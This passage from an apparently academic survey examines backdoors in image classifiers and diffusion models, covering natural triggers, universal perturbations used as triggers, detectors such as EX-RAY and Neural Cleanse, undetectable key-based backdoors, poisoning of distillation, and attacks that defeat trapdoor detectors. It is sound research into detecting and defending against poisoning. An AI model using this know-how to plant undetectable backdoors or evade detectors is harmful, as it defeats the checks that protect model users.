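These are the best results over five or six target classes, so an average class is probably less vulnerable. They also include images already in the target class, so chance is about 10%. The first row means little because a picture that is half airplane arguably contains an airplane, just as a photograph with a tennis ball pasted in contains a tennis ball. Warps mostly failed, and Tao and colleagues say this is because such distortions do not occur in real photographs. Natural triggers also exist for text. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a sentiment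 classifier misjudge about 90% of film reviews.

A natural trigger that adds the same fixed pattern to every image is a targeted UAP. Other natural triggers extend the idea to patches, filters and changes computed from the image. Tao and colleagues distinguish natural triggers from UAPs because a UAP, as first defined, has no target class and limits how much each pixel can change. But targeted UAPs exist too, and whoever computes a UAP chooses how large the limit is.

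### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues think that natural triggers come mainly from the training data, where models learn simple regularities such as colours that happen to occur with a class. Their main evidence is that triggers transfer between models. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked on more than 70% of images, although one kind worked on only about half with some models. They also trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the training data. The triggers for all three consisted mostly of blue pixels, and a trigger computed for one model worked on 81% to 96% of images when tried on another.

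This result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account that models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. It is weaker evidence that the dataset is the cause. Two random selections of 80% share most of their images, so the experiment hardly varied the data. Nobody removed the suspected regularity from the dataset to see whether the trigger disappeared.

Architecture also affects how well a trigger works. Triggers computed for a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on a vision transformer trained on the same data. A trigger computed for the transformer contained features of the target class and succeeded on 80.4% of images on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet-50. Changes to the training procedure had smaller effects. For example, smaller training batches lowered success rates by around 20 percentage points.

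A defender can try to tell natural triggers from implanted ones by testing a recovered pattern on a separately trained clean model. A simple implanted patch should have almost no effect on that model, while many natural triggers would transfer to it. But the defender needs a trustworthy model for the same task, and a natural trigger that depends on one architecture could fail to transfer and be mistaken for an implanted one.

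Existing defences also affect natural and implanted triggers differently. STRIP lays other clean images over a suspicious input and checks how much the predictions vary. An implanted trigger usually keeps forcing the same prediction, so unusually low variation suggests a backdoor. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural patches that worked on all classes, and it let through at least 20% of triggered images on 16 of 20 ImageNet models. *Fine-pruning* deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that a backdoor uses them. It hardly affected natural patches. Both results make sense if a natural trigger works through the features that the model uses for ordinary images.

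### Comparing the trigger with the classes

EX-RAY turns that idea into a test by comparing the features a trigger changes with those that separate the source class from the target class. The two sets should largely overlap if the trigger is natural, but not if it was planted. Liu and colleagues describe a clean ImageNet model that classified 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels was added. The patch looked like a junco's eye and beak. On CIFAR-10, one natural trigger for "deer" resembled antlers, an association that Khaddaj and colleagues also mention.

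The test splits the network at a late layer. Let $g(x)$ be the activations there and $h$ the rest of the network, and let $x_v$ and $x_t$ be images of the source class $v$ and the target class $t$. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the features such that

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v) + M \odot g(x_t)\big) = t$$

and

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v) + (1-M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = v.$$

The first condition requires that copying the masked features from the target image into the source image changes the model's answer to $t$. The second requires that copying the same features from the source image into the target image changes the answer to $v$. Both are necessary because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target class.

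The defender computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from source images with and without the recovered trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \, \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. It also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job, changing the answers as intended on more than 80% of images. If all the recovered triggers are natural, the model passes as clean.

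Liu and colleagues tried this on models from three TrojAI rounds. The table gives error rates for ABS alone and then with EX-RAY added.

| Models and planted trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 39% → 3% | 8% → 28% |
| Round 2, colour filter | 53% → 6% | 6% → 26% |
| Round 3, polygon | 41% → 9% | 7% → 21% |
| Round 3, colour filter | 66% → 8% | 15% → 41% |
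| Round 4, polygon | 70% → 11% | 4% → 27% |
| Round 4, colour filter | 75% → 9% | 8% → 33% |

EX-RAY removed most false alarms, but it also labelled a substantial share of the backdoored models as clean. The tradeoff was worse with Neural Cleanse, where false alarms fell from 332 to 73 of the 552 clean models, but the number of backdoors found fell from 180 to 127 of 252, so the combination missed about half of them. A user who worries more about missing a backdoor than about discarding a clean model might prefer to use the detector without EX-RAY. The competition scored both kinds of error, and EX-RAY raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4 on test models whose status the organisers kept secret.

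Two errors by EX-RAY show the limits of this idea. In one clean model, the source and target signs were so alike that an arbitrary small change was enough to make the model confuse them. The recovered trigger did not resemble the difference between the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. Because a planted trigger can also use a feature that really separates the classes, a trigger's features are evidence of its origin but not proof.

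Natural triggers were also harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images containing the recovered triggers. They then searched for triggers again and measured how large one had to be to work. In the backdoored models, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the average size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This would be expected if removing a natural trigger also removes a feature that helps with ordinary images, though ten models are a small sample.

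### Starting the search from a universal perturbation

*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) uses the similarity between UAPs and triggers. It first computes a targeted UAP for each class from about 300 images. It then splits each UAP into a mask and a pattern and refines both, with a loss that favours the target class, a small mask and a result that looks like the original image. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the refined UAP for the backdoor's target class had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8 for the other classes.

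Xu and colleagues hoped that this starting point would keep the search from mistaking class features for a trigger. It probably doesn't in general, because Park and colleagues found recognisable parts of the target class in targeted UAPs. Still, the method found backdoors well in a test on 240 models.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor | 93 found | 98 found |
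| 45 models for ten ImageNet classes, with a patch backdoor | 44 found | 44 found |
| 15 CIFAR-10 models with a "latent" patch backdoor | 11 found | 14 found |
| 15 CIFAR-10 models with a trigger that changes with the image | 0 found | 15 found |
| 65 clean CIFAR-10 models | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |

In total, Xu and colleagues found 171 of 175 backdoors, and Neural Cleanse found 148. Most of the difference, 18 of 23 models, comes from the two less conventional kinds of trigger. Every backdoor in the test had a single target class, and the test included no clean ImageNet models.

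Neither method flagged any of the 65 clean models, so the test can't show whether starting from a UAP reduces false alarms. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms here, although it raised 332 in TrojAI and Tao and colleagues found natural patches in every CIFAR-10 model. The triggers it recovered from the clean CIFAR-10 models averaged 40 to 50 in size, compared with about 9 for small planted patches. Natural triggers existed in these models, but presumably none stood out because they were similar in size for all classes. A natural trigger causes a false alarm when one class is much easier to reach than the others, as with two nearly identical traffic signs.

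### What trigger inversion can miss

Inversion methods won nine of the first eleven TrojAI rounds, but part of that success came from the kinds of backdoor that researchers tested. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor more easily when its trigger still worked with added noise ($r^2 = 0.60$). Such a trigger has many working variants for the search to find. A backdoor that responds only to a precise pattern can be much harder to recover and still work just as well for the attacker.

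Researchers still use trigger inversion as a standard check. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies backdoors in pretrained image encoders, includes a version of Neural Cleanse among its tests. This version ranks classes by the average size of the recovered mask and treats the smallest masks as the most suspicious, as the original method did in 2019. The ranking measures how vulnerable each class is to a small trigger, so a class can still rank as the most suspicious because of a natural trigger rather than an implanted one.

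### Backdoors that need a secret key

The detectors above rely on a difference in a trigger's size or in the features it uses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that the difference can instead lie in who can exploit the weakness. A dishonest trainer who holds a secret key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a chosen answer. The change may vary from input to input, so there may be no fixed pattern for a defender to recover. To anyone without the key, the classifier looks like one trained honestly.

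The result has two versions, which differ in what the defender can see. The first applies to any classifier, but only against a defender who can query the model without looking inside it. It assumes secure digital signatures, which let people verify who wrote a message. No efficient algorithm can then find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. A defender who has seen some of the trainer's altered inputs still can't make a new one.

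The second version holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features (a fixed set of randomly chosen waves) and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. For the Fourier model, the guarantee depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) having no efficient solution. For the network, it depends on a problem about finding a hidden pattern in random data being similarly hard. The paper leaves open whether the guarantees extend to other popular training methods.

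A natural trigger is harder to keep secret. Tao and colleagues found theirs with gradient descent and, in most cases, a few hundred images, and anyone else with the weights could do the same. The second version of the theorem rules out any efficient search that exposes the backdoor in tampered models but finds nothing like it in honest ones, because such a search would tell the two apart. A backdoored model can therefore differ from a clean one in a way that matters a great deal to an attacker but that no practical test reveals.

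The result also limits what tests of adversarial robustness can establish. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial perturbations. If a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, every input would have an adversarial perturbation that the trainer could compute, but no efficient test could distinguish the classifier from a robust one. A defender can try to disable such a backdoor without detecting it, for instance by averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This requires a limit on the size of the trainer's changes to the input, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes.

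## Universal perturbations used as backdoor triggers

Several backdoor attacks since 2021 have used a UAP as the trigger. A UAP is often easier to implant than an arbitrary pattern, but it also works to some degree on clean models, so a high ASR does not show that the attacker implanted a backdoor.

### Why correct labels make an arbitrary trigger hard to implant

Suppose the content of an image puts the logit of its true class $m$ above that of the target class $t$, and the trigger adds $s$ to the logit of $t$. The attack works on that image if $s > m$. An arbitrary trigger has an $s$ of about zero in a clean model, so training has to supply all of it. A UAP aimed at $t$ already has a positive $s$ in a clean model, so training has to add less.

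How much the head start matters depends on the labels. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the image's label. Under this loss, each training image pushes its label's logit up with strength $1-p$. In dirty-label poisoning, a bird with the trigger is labeled "truck". If the model gives "truck" a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, and it stays strong until the trigger outweighs the bird, as the attacker needs it to. In clean-label poisoning, the image with the trigger is a real truck, and once the model gives "truck" a probability of 95%, the push is only 0.05. The model can fit the training data without the trigger outweighing the content of another class, so $s$ can stop growing far below $m$.

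A model trained from scratch on poisoned data does not respond to a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) at first. It learns part of the response from the clean images, because UAPs contain some features that separately trained networks share.

Turner and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to their poisoned images, which strengthened the push by lowering $p$, but their trigger was still a plain pattern. AdvDoor, a 2021 attack, used an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how noticeable different attacks are, describes this trigger as a targeted UAP. AdvDoor also changed the labels and reached an ASR of 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

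Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, tried the same kind of trigger with correct labels. They poisoned 1% of the training set and measured success on images from one source class at a time. On MNIST, the average ASR over all 90 pairs of source and target digit was 78.7%, but it was 24.7% for turning a 3 into a 1. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 82% to 96%, depending on the architecture. Like Turner and colleagues, they blame the failures on images too easy to recognise without the trigger. They then adjusted the poisoned images so that training on them would also strengthen the response to the trigger, which raised the MNIST average to 97.0%.

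Their most useful comparison for measuring the head start used two 8 by 8 pixel patches, one an arbitrary colourful patch and the other computed as a UAP. The rest of the attack was the same.

| Architecture (CIFAR-10, correct labels) | ASR, arbitrary patch | ASR, patch computed as a UAP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 95.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| VGG-11 | 25.3% | 97.4% |

The average gain is 46 percentage points. Part of it may come from easier learning, and part from the effect the computed patch would have on a clean model anyway. Lederer and colleagues also noticed that the search for a UAP worked poorly on MobileNet-V2, and that the attack did well where the search had gone well, which would happen under either explanation.

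### Triggers for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoored model produces a fixed image of the attacker's choice when the starting noise contains the trigger. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) computed a trigger by searching for a perturbation that fools an image classifier, then used it to poison the training of diffusion models. At a poison rate of 5%, the trigger produced the attacker's image every time on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack that used a visible pair of glasses as the trigger succeeded 56% of the time.

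The head start can't explain this result, because a small perturbation wouldn't be expected to make a clean diffusion model draw one particular picture of a hat. At a poison rate of zero, the similarity between the output and the attacker's image was 0.0004, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper gives the same value for all three attacks it compares, so this may be a single measurement of the clean model rather than a separate test of each trigger. With 2% poisoning, the similarity was 0.96 for the new trigger and about 0.01 for the earlier attacks.

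The ability to fool classifiers does not explain it either. A UAP made by the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached an ASR of only 44% as a trigger, and a newer type of UAP that also distorts the image reached 0%. Han and colleagues think that a good trigger must shift the distribution of the starting noise enough for the model to detect. If so, the diffusion model learns the perturbation much like any other faint pattern, and the trigger is a UAP only for the classifier used to compute it.

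### Changing the input and the weights together

Using a UAP as a trigger splits the work of the attack between the input and the model. Pang and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from such a split. They minimised

$$L(\theta, x, t) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

over both the image $x$ and the weights $\theta$, changing each in turn. Here $\ell_f$ is the size of the change to the image, and $\ell_s$ is the share of other images that the model now classifies differently. In the main experiments, the attack had to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The researchers expressed each cost as a fraction of what the attack would need if it changed only the image or only the weights.

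Allowing a small image change greatly reduced the side effects on other images, and allowing small side effects greatly reduced the image change needed. On traffic signs, 5% of the full image change was enough to remove more than 48% of the side effects. On CIFAR-10, allowing 10% of the full side effects reduced the image change by 37%. However, the side effects were already small, since changing only the weights lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.8 percentage points across the four datasets.

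The two changes also had more effect together than separately. On photographs of skin lesions, with each cost held at 20% of its full value, changing only the image gave the target class a probability of about 0.25, changing only the weights gave about 0.4, and changing both gave more than 0.8.

Pang and colleagues explain the savings geometrically. To misclassify an unaltered image, the attacker has to bend the boundary between two classes until it passes the image. Every other image inside the bulge changes class too. If the attacker first moves the image a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge only has to be $1-z$ times as high. They treat the bulge as a slice cut from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. When the slice is shallow, its volume shrinks by a factor of about

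$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

With $d = 50$ and $z = 0.1$, the factor is 0.07, so moving the image a tenth of the way would remove 93% of the side effects. The measured reduction is smaller because real boundaries are not spheres and images do not fill the space evenly. By the same argument, if a trigger already moves images part of the way to the target class, the attacker needs to distort the model less.

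The researchers tested this on TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack that designs the trigger first and then retrains the model. Their version adjusted the trigger and the weights together. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, its attack success rate (ASR) was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. Both success rates were measured on tampered models, so it is unclear how much of the gain the improved trigger would have achieved on a clean one.

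### The trigger-only test

Researchers can test whether a trigger depends on a backdoor by applying it to a clean model. Wang and Zhao made this test central to *BackWeak* (November 2025), which studies attacks on *knowledge distillation*, where a user trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a teacher with a backdoor, hoping that students will inherit it. ADBA, an earlier attack of this kind, computes its trigger by an optimisation much like a UAP search. Wang and Zhao suspected that this trigger would work even on a model without a backdoor.

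The table gives their results for teachers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes. The trigger's own effect is how much adding the trigger increases the share of images that a model assigns to the target class, in percentage points.

| | ASR, clean teacher | ASR, tampered teacher | Trigger's own effect, clean → tampered | Accuracy, clean → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41% | 97.64% | 85.1 → 71.3 | 90.6% → 73.8% |
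| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.18% | 90.09% | 6.0 → 17.6 | 74.1% → 27.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.89% | 99.97% | 3.2 → 89.0 | 90.6% → 88.0% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.76% | 99.92% | 5.4 → 94.8 | 74.1% → 71.7% |

(The two clean-teacher figures for ADBA on ImageNet-50 do not quite fit together, but both are small.)

BackWeak also optimises its trigger, but stops strengthening it once its attack success rate (ASR) on the clean model reaches 5%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 4.89% to 99.97% after tampering, while accuracy fell by less than three points. Almost all of the trigger's effect therefore depends on the tampering, so the attacker did implant a backdoor.

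On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger already succeeded on 94.41% of images with a clean teacher. The tampered teacher's 97.64% is only 3.2 points higher, so it is hardly evidence of a backdoor. The trigger also worked slightly better on a student that had learned from a clean teacher, which gave the target class on 95.6% of triggered images, than on a student of the same design that had learned from the tampered teacher, which did so on 91.6%.

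The tampering may still have implanted something despite the small difference, because a trigger that starts at 94% has little room to improve. The trigger's own effect, which is more informative, fell from 85.1 to 71.3 points because the tampered teacher assigned about 27% of images to the target class even without the trigger, compared with about 10% for a clean teacher.

Wang and Zhao's charge that ADBA mostly builds UAPs holds for their CIFAR-10 experiment but not for the ImageNet-50 one. On ImageNet-50, ADBA's trigger succeeded on 1.18% of images with a clean teacher, which Wang and Zhao attribute to the larger images. The trigger was therefore not a UAP, and the 90.09% success rate after tampering must come from changes to the model.

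The 90.09% is not evidence of a working backdoor either. The table implies that the tampered teacher assigned about 73% of ImageNet-50 images to the target class without any trigger, and that the trigger raised this by only 17.6 points. Most of the apparent success therefore didn't depend on the trigger. A trigger-only test would miss this because it uses only the clean model. A complete check would test both the clean and tampered models, each with and without the trigger.

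It is uncertain how far these results apply to the original ADBA. Its code was not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. They also limited the trigger to 1/31 of the pixel range, whereas the tightest limit in the original experiments was 1/10. The damage on ImageNet-50 may be partly because the trigger was too faint for the method.

### An apparent backdoor with nothing implanted

Wang and Zhao also examined SCAR, an attack whose trigger is supposed to have no effect on the teacher and work only on students. They built a simplified version with no step that implants a backdoor. It computes a UAP against a clean teacher and a clean student, then trains a new teacher to classify images correctly despite the UAP. They then distilled students from that new teacher in three ways.

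| Pixel limit of the trigger | Trigger's own effect, clean teacher | ASR, trained teacher | ASR, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4–5% |
| 16/255 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 30–34% |
| 24/255 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61–69% |
| 32/255 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 84–88% |

The teacher learned to resist the UAP, but its students gained little of that resistance. Someone who tested only the teacher and the students would see what looked like a backdoor that was inactive in the teacher but active in the students. When Wang and Zhao used BackWeak's weak trigger instead, the students' ASR was about 2%.

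The simplified version shows that SCAR's pattern of results can arise without a backdoor. SCAR's own experiments are consistent with this, since the attack failed completely when a simple patch replaced the optimised trigger. However, the simplified version leaves out SCAR's main component, a simulation of the distillation process, so it doesn't prove that SCAR works in the same way.

### From arbitrary patterns to full universal perturbations

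These triggers range from patterns that a clean model ignores to patterns that fool it without any tampering. The table shows where five of them fall in this range, all tested on CIFAR-10 with the same type of teacher.

| Trigger | Trigger's own effect, clean teacher | ASR, tampered teacher |
|---|---|---|
| White patch, 5 by 5 pixels | 0.6 points | 98.5% |
| BackWeak, strengthened up to 5% ASR on a clean model | 3.2 points | 99.97% |
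| BackWeak, strengthened up to 20% | 12.6 points | 100% |
| ADBA, with a stronger penalty on the trigger's size | 55.3 points | 90.8% |
| ADBA, standard setting | 85.1 points | 97.6% |

Only the first two stay within the margin of about 10 points that Wang and Zhao allow. Triggers range from the white patch, which is arbitrary, to a natural trigger found in a clean model.

In the middle of the scale, an attack can depend on both the trigger and the tampering. With the stronger size penalty, ADBA's trigger would succeed on roughly 60% of images with a clean teacher, so tampering added about 30 points. When Wang and Zhao increased the penalty further, the trigger had no effect on a clean model, and the ASR after tampering was 8%. They conclude that ADBA depends on its trigger being adversarial. But the penalty also shrinks the trigger, which may have become too small for the model to learn.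 The white patch shows that a model can learn a trigger with almost no adversarial effect.

The two BackWeak triggers show more directly that a backdoor works better when its trigger already has some effect on a clean model. On ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao's weaker trigger had an ASR of 7% on a clean teacher, and their stronger one had 22%. Both had an ASR of nearly 100% on the tampered teacher, but among students trained to match that teacher's outputs, the ASR was 43% with the weaker trigger and 89% with the stronger one. This 46-point difference is much larger than the 15-point difference on the clean teacher. The tampered teacher's accuracy was also slightly higher with the stronger trigger, by 0.8 points on ImageNet-50 and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. *BackWeak* gives an explanation similar to that of Pang and colleagues: images with the stronger trigger already lie closer to the target class, so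 the model can learn the association with less distortion.

A trigger's place on the scale depends little on how visible it is. Raising BackWeak's pixel limit from 8/255 to 32/255, with the limit on its adversarial effect unchanged, increased its ASR on the clean CIFAR-10 teacher only from 4.9% to 6.2%. A UAP with the same 32/255 limit had an effect of nearly 90 points.

### Attacks published without the test

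Wang and Zhao name PatchBackdoor, BadMerging and ADBA as attacks that use UAP-like triggers without identifying them as such. They consider it debatable whether these are backdoor attacks. They also suggest that earlier work on distillation attacks did not test the triggers on clean models. Lederer and colleagues did include such a test, but its results appear only as baselines in one graph.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, also report no ASR for a clean model. They computed a separate faint trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to make a clean ResNet-18 assign triggered images to that class. They then poisoned two training images per class, 0.16% of the dataset, and trained a new ResNet-18. The average ASR was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for an earlier attack with visible triggers. Since they designed the triggers to fool a clean network of the same architecture, some of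 the 72% could be ordinary transfer of adversarial perturbations.

Their other experiments partly fill the gap. If poisoning doesn't weaken a trigger, the trigger's ASR without poisoning is at most its ASR at the lowest poison rate.

| Victim model | ASR at 0.16% poisoning | ASR at 0.62% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 72.0% | 93.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 5.1% | 75.4% |
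| CIFAR-10 model | 23.3% | 72.0% |

Poisoning must account for at least 70 percentage points of the final ASR on the vision transformer and at least 49 on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet-18, the lower bound is only 22 points by the same reasoning. The attack therefore does implant backdoors, but its most striking result, the 72% ASR from two images per class, most needs a clean-model control.

The missing control also makes tests of defences hard to interpret. Cleaning a model's weights can remove an implanted response but not the effect the trigger has on any clean model. One such defence, neural attention distillation, cut BackWeak's ASR from 99.97% to 5.8%, close to the 4.89% of a clean teacher. Against the attack of Lin and colleagues at the lowest poison rate, the same defence left an ASR of 67%. Either triggers that work partly as UAPs or a weaker application of the defence would produce this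 result. Lin and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy to 2 points, whereas the defence lowered accuracy by 17 points in the BackWeak test.

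## Whether adversarial attacks on a backdoored model find the backdoor

A backdoor trigger is a change to the input that makes the model answer wrongly, so an adversarial attack might find it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that if the trigger's change to each image fits within the attack's budget, an ideal attack succeeds on at least as many images as the trigger does. But the proof shows only that the attack could find the trigger, and it may instead find a change unrelated to the backdoor.

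Adversarial attacks often can't reproduce a backdoor trigger because it exceeds their perturbation limit. For example, PGD with the usual limit of 8/255 can't reproduce a white patch, though it could still find a fainter pattern that causes the same response inside the model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the backdoor in the perturbation's appearance, the wrong class it produces, and the activations it causes.

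### Trapdoors

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built a defence on the assumption that attacks find backdoors. The owner of a model plants a backdoor, called a *trapdoor*, for each class that needs protection. An attack aimed at class $t$ should then find the trapdoor for $t$, because that is the easiest way to reach the class. The owner knows how the trapdoor changes the model's activations and can recognise an attack that changes them in the same way.

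To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues blended a square of random noise, 6 by 6 pixels, into the corner of some training images at a weight of 0.1 and labelled those images $t$. To protect every class, they gave each one its own set of five smaller squares. After training, they computed a *signature* for each trapdoor $\Delta_t$, which is the average activation it causes in the layer before the output:

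$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(x + \Delta_t)\right].$$

When the model assigns an input $x$ to class $t$, the detector raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between $g(x)$ and $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold to allow a chosen rate of false alarms on clean images.

Shan and colleagues tested six attack methods on models that classify digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor protecting every class and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples for every combination of attack and model, and 98% to 100% of those made with PGD. The trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about one percentage point, even in the face model, which had one trapdoor per person.

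Two comparisons show that the trapdoors changed what the attacks found. First, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on models with trapdoors and about as often on models without them, but the similarity measure did not separate adversarial from clean images in models without trapdoors. Second, when every class has a trapdoor, the detector compares a genuine image of class $t$ with the signature for $t$ and usually raises no alarm. The adversarial examples must therefore have resembled the trapdoor more closely than genuine images of the class did. Any two images that a model assigns to the same class are likely to have somewhat similar activations, but that alone would not explain this difference.

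The paper's theorems show that an adversarial example will succeed if its activations are close enough to those of a trapdoored image. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that an attack will find such an example, so the evidence that trapdoors attract attacks comes from the experiments.

### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

The six attacks were not designed to avoid the trapdoor. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) tested an attack designed to fool both the model and the detector. Within the original budget of 8/255, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.02, meaning that in 98% of comparisons the detector rated the adversarial image as less like the trapdoor than a clean image. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacks.

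Carlini found that an attacker who did not know the signature could also defeat the defence, by using the average activation of ordinary adversarial examples as an estimate of the signature. This is further evidence that ordinary attacks lead to the trapdoor, since the estimate would not have worked otherwise.

Shan and colleagues then amended the defence to compare only a random selection of neurons. On the digit task, an attacker who knew the trapdoor succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector and about 40% of the time when the detector used 5% of the neurons. Carlini did not test the amended version, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes attacks that evaded a version with randomly chosen neurons on CIFAR-10, again at 8/255. The defence's designers confirmed the result.

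A planted backdoor can therefore attract attacks without removing the model's other weaknesses, though these may differ from a clean model's. When Shan and colleagues computed targeted adversarial examples on a clean model, at most 3% worked on its trapdoored counterpart. They had not expected this, and suggest that a trapdoored model has to learn a distribution of images that the clean model never saw. Both models learned from the same photographs, so the figure is surprisingly low if adversarial perturbations mostly use features of the natural data. In a different setting, about half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD perturbations transferred between clean networks.

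### Visible traces of the trigger

A trapdoor's owner recognises it by its activations. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether a person who knows nothing about a trigger could see it in adversarial examples. With an ordinary network this is difficult, because the perturbations look like noise. They therefore attacked a smoothed version of the network:

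$$k_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\eta}\left[k(D(x + \eta)) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier adds random noise $\eta$ to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a separate denoising network $D$, and returns the class that the original network $k$ chooses most often. Small irregular changes have little effect on this vote, so an attack has to make larger and more orderly ones. People can often recognise features of the new class in the attacked image.

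In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pandas from airplanes, with a backdoor that made the networks classify pandas with the trigger as airplanes. With only two classes, any successful attack on a panda produces the target class, so the predicted class can't show whether the attack found the backdoor. However, the perturbed pandas had dense patches of colour that were much less common when the same attack was used on a clean network. When Sun and colleagues changed the colour of the trigger, the colour of the patches mostly changed with it. The exception was a trigger made of random noise.

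The attack recovered the trigger's colour more reliably than its exact pattern. Sun and colleagues selected suspicious patches by eye and used them, or plain squares of the same colour, as new triggers. These worked as well as the original trigger or better on models trained on ImageNet and models from the TrojAI competition. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so the new triggers exploited the backdoor and were not just adversarial patches that would work on any model.

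This control makes the result good evidence that a patch backdoor responds to many patterns besides the one the attacker chose. Sun and colleagues conclude that such a backdoor is never really secret, though their conclusion doesn't extend to the backdoors with secret keys described earlier. They considered mainly patch triggers and warn that their experience may have helped them pick good patches.

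### Which class an untargeted attack produces

If adversarial attacks tend to find the backdoor, even untargeted attacks should often produce the backdoor's target class. Mu, Niu and colleagues first reported this effect in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), and Niu, Sun and colleagues extended the work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A clean model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, but a backdoored model assigned more than 40% of the perturbed images to the target class.

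One class might be easier to reach than the others, so the researchers made each of the ten classes the target in turn. The most common wrong answer changed with the target. They also tested backdoors that send each class to the next one in the list, and the most common wrong answer was again the class the backdoor was meant to produce. Niu and colleagues report the same pattern for patches, blended triggers, stripes, warps and triggers that a second network generates for each image. It also held on traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes, under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits.

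Niu and colleagues then compared activations in the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a backdoored model's adversarial examples and images with the trigger was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the type of backdoor. The distance between those adversarial examples and a clean model's was 1.60 to 2.64. They infer that adversarial examples and triggers tend to activate the same neurons, and suggest that an attack easily finds the "backdoor neurons" that the trigger uses.

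The distances are weaker evidence than they seem. A backdoored model assigns triggered images and many of its adversarial examples to the target class, whereas a clean model's adversarial examples are spread over all the classes. The first distance would therefore be smaller even if adversarial examples and triggered images had only their predicted class in common. In Niu and colleagues' plot of the activations, most of the adversarial images, the triggered images and genuine images of the target class lie close together. A better test would be whether adversarial examples are closer to triggered images than to genuine images of the target class, which is roughly what the trapdoor detector measures.

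### What the linear theorem guarantees

Niu and colleagues also prove a result for a linear classifier whose clean training images occupy only some of the available dimensions, much as in the analysis by Manoj and Blum. The attacker adds a fixed pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training images. The model has $K$ classes and separates the clean training images by a margin $\tau$. If $r$ is an adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ is its component along the trigger, then, after simplification, the theorem states that

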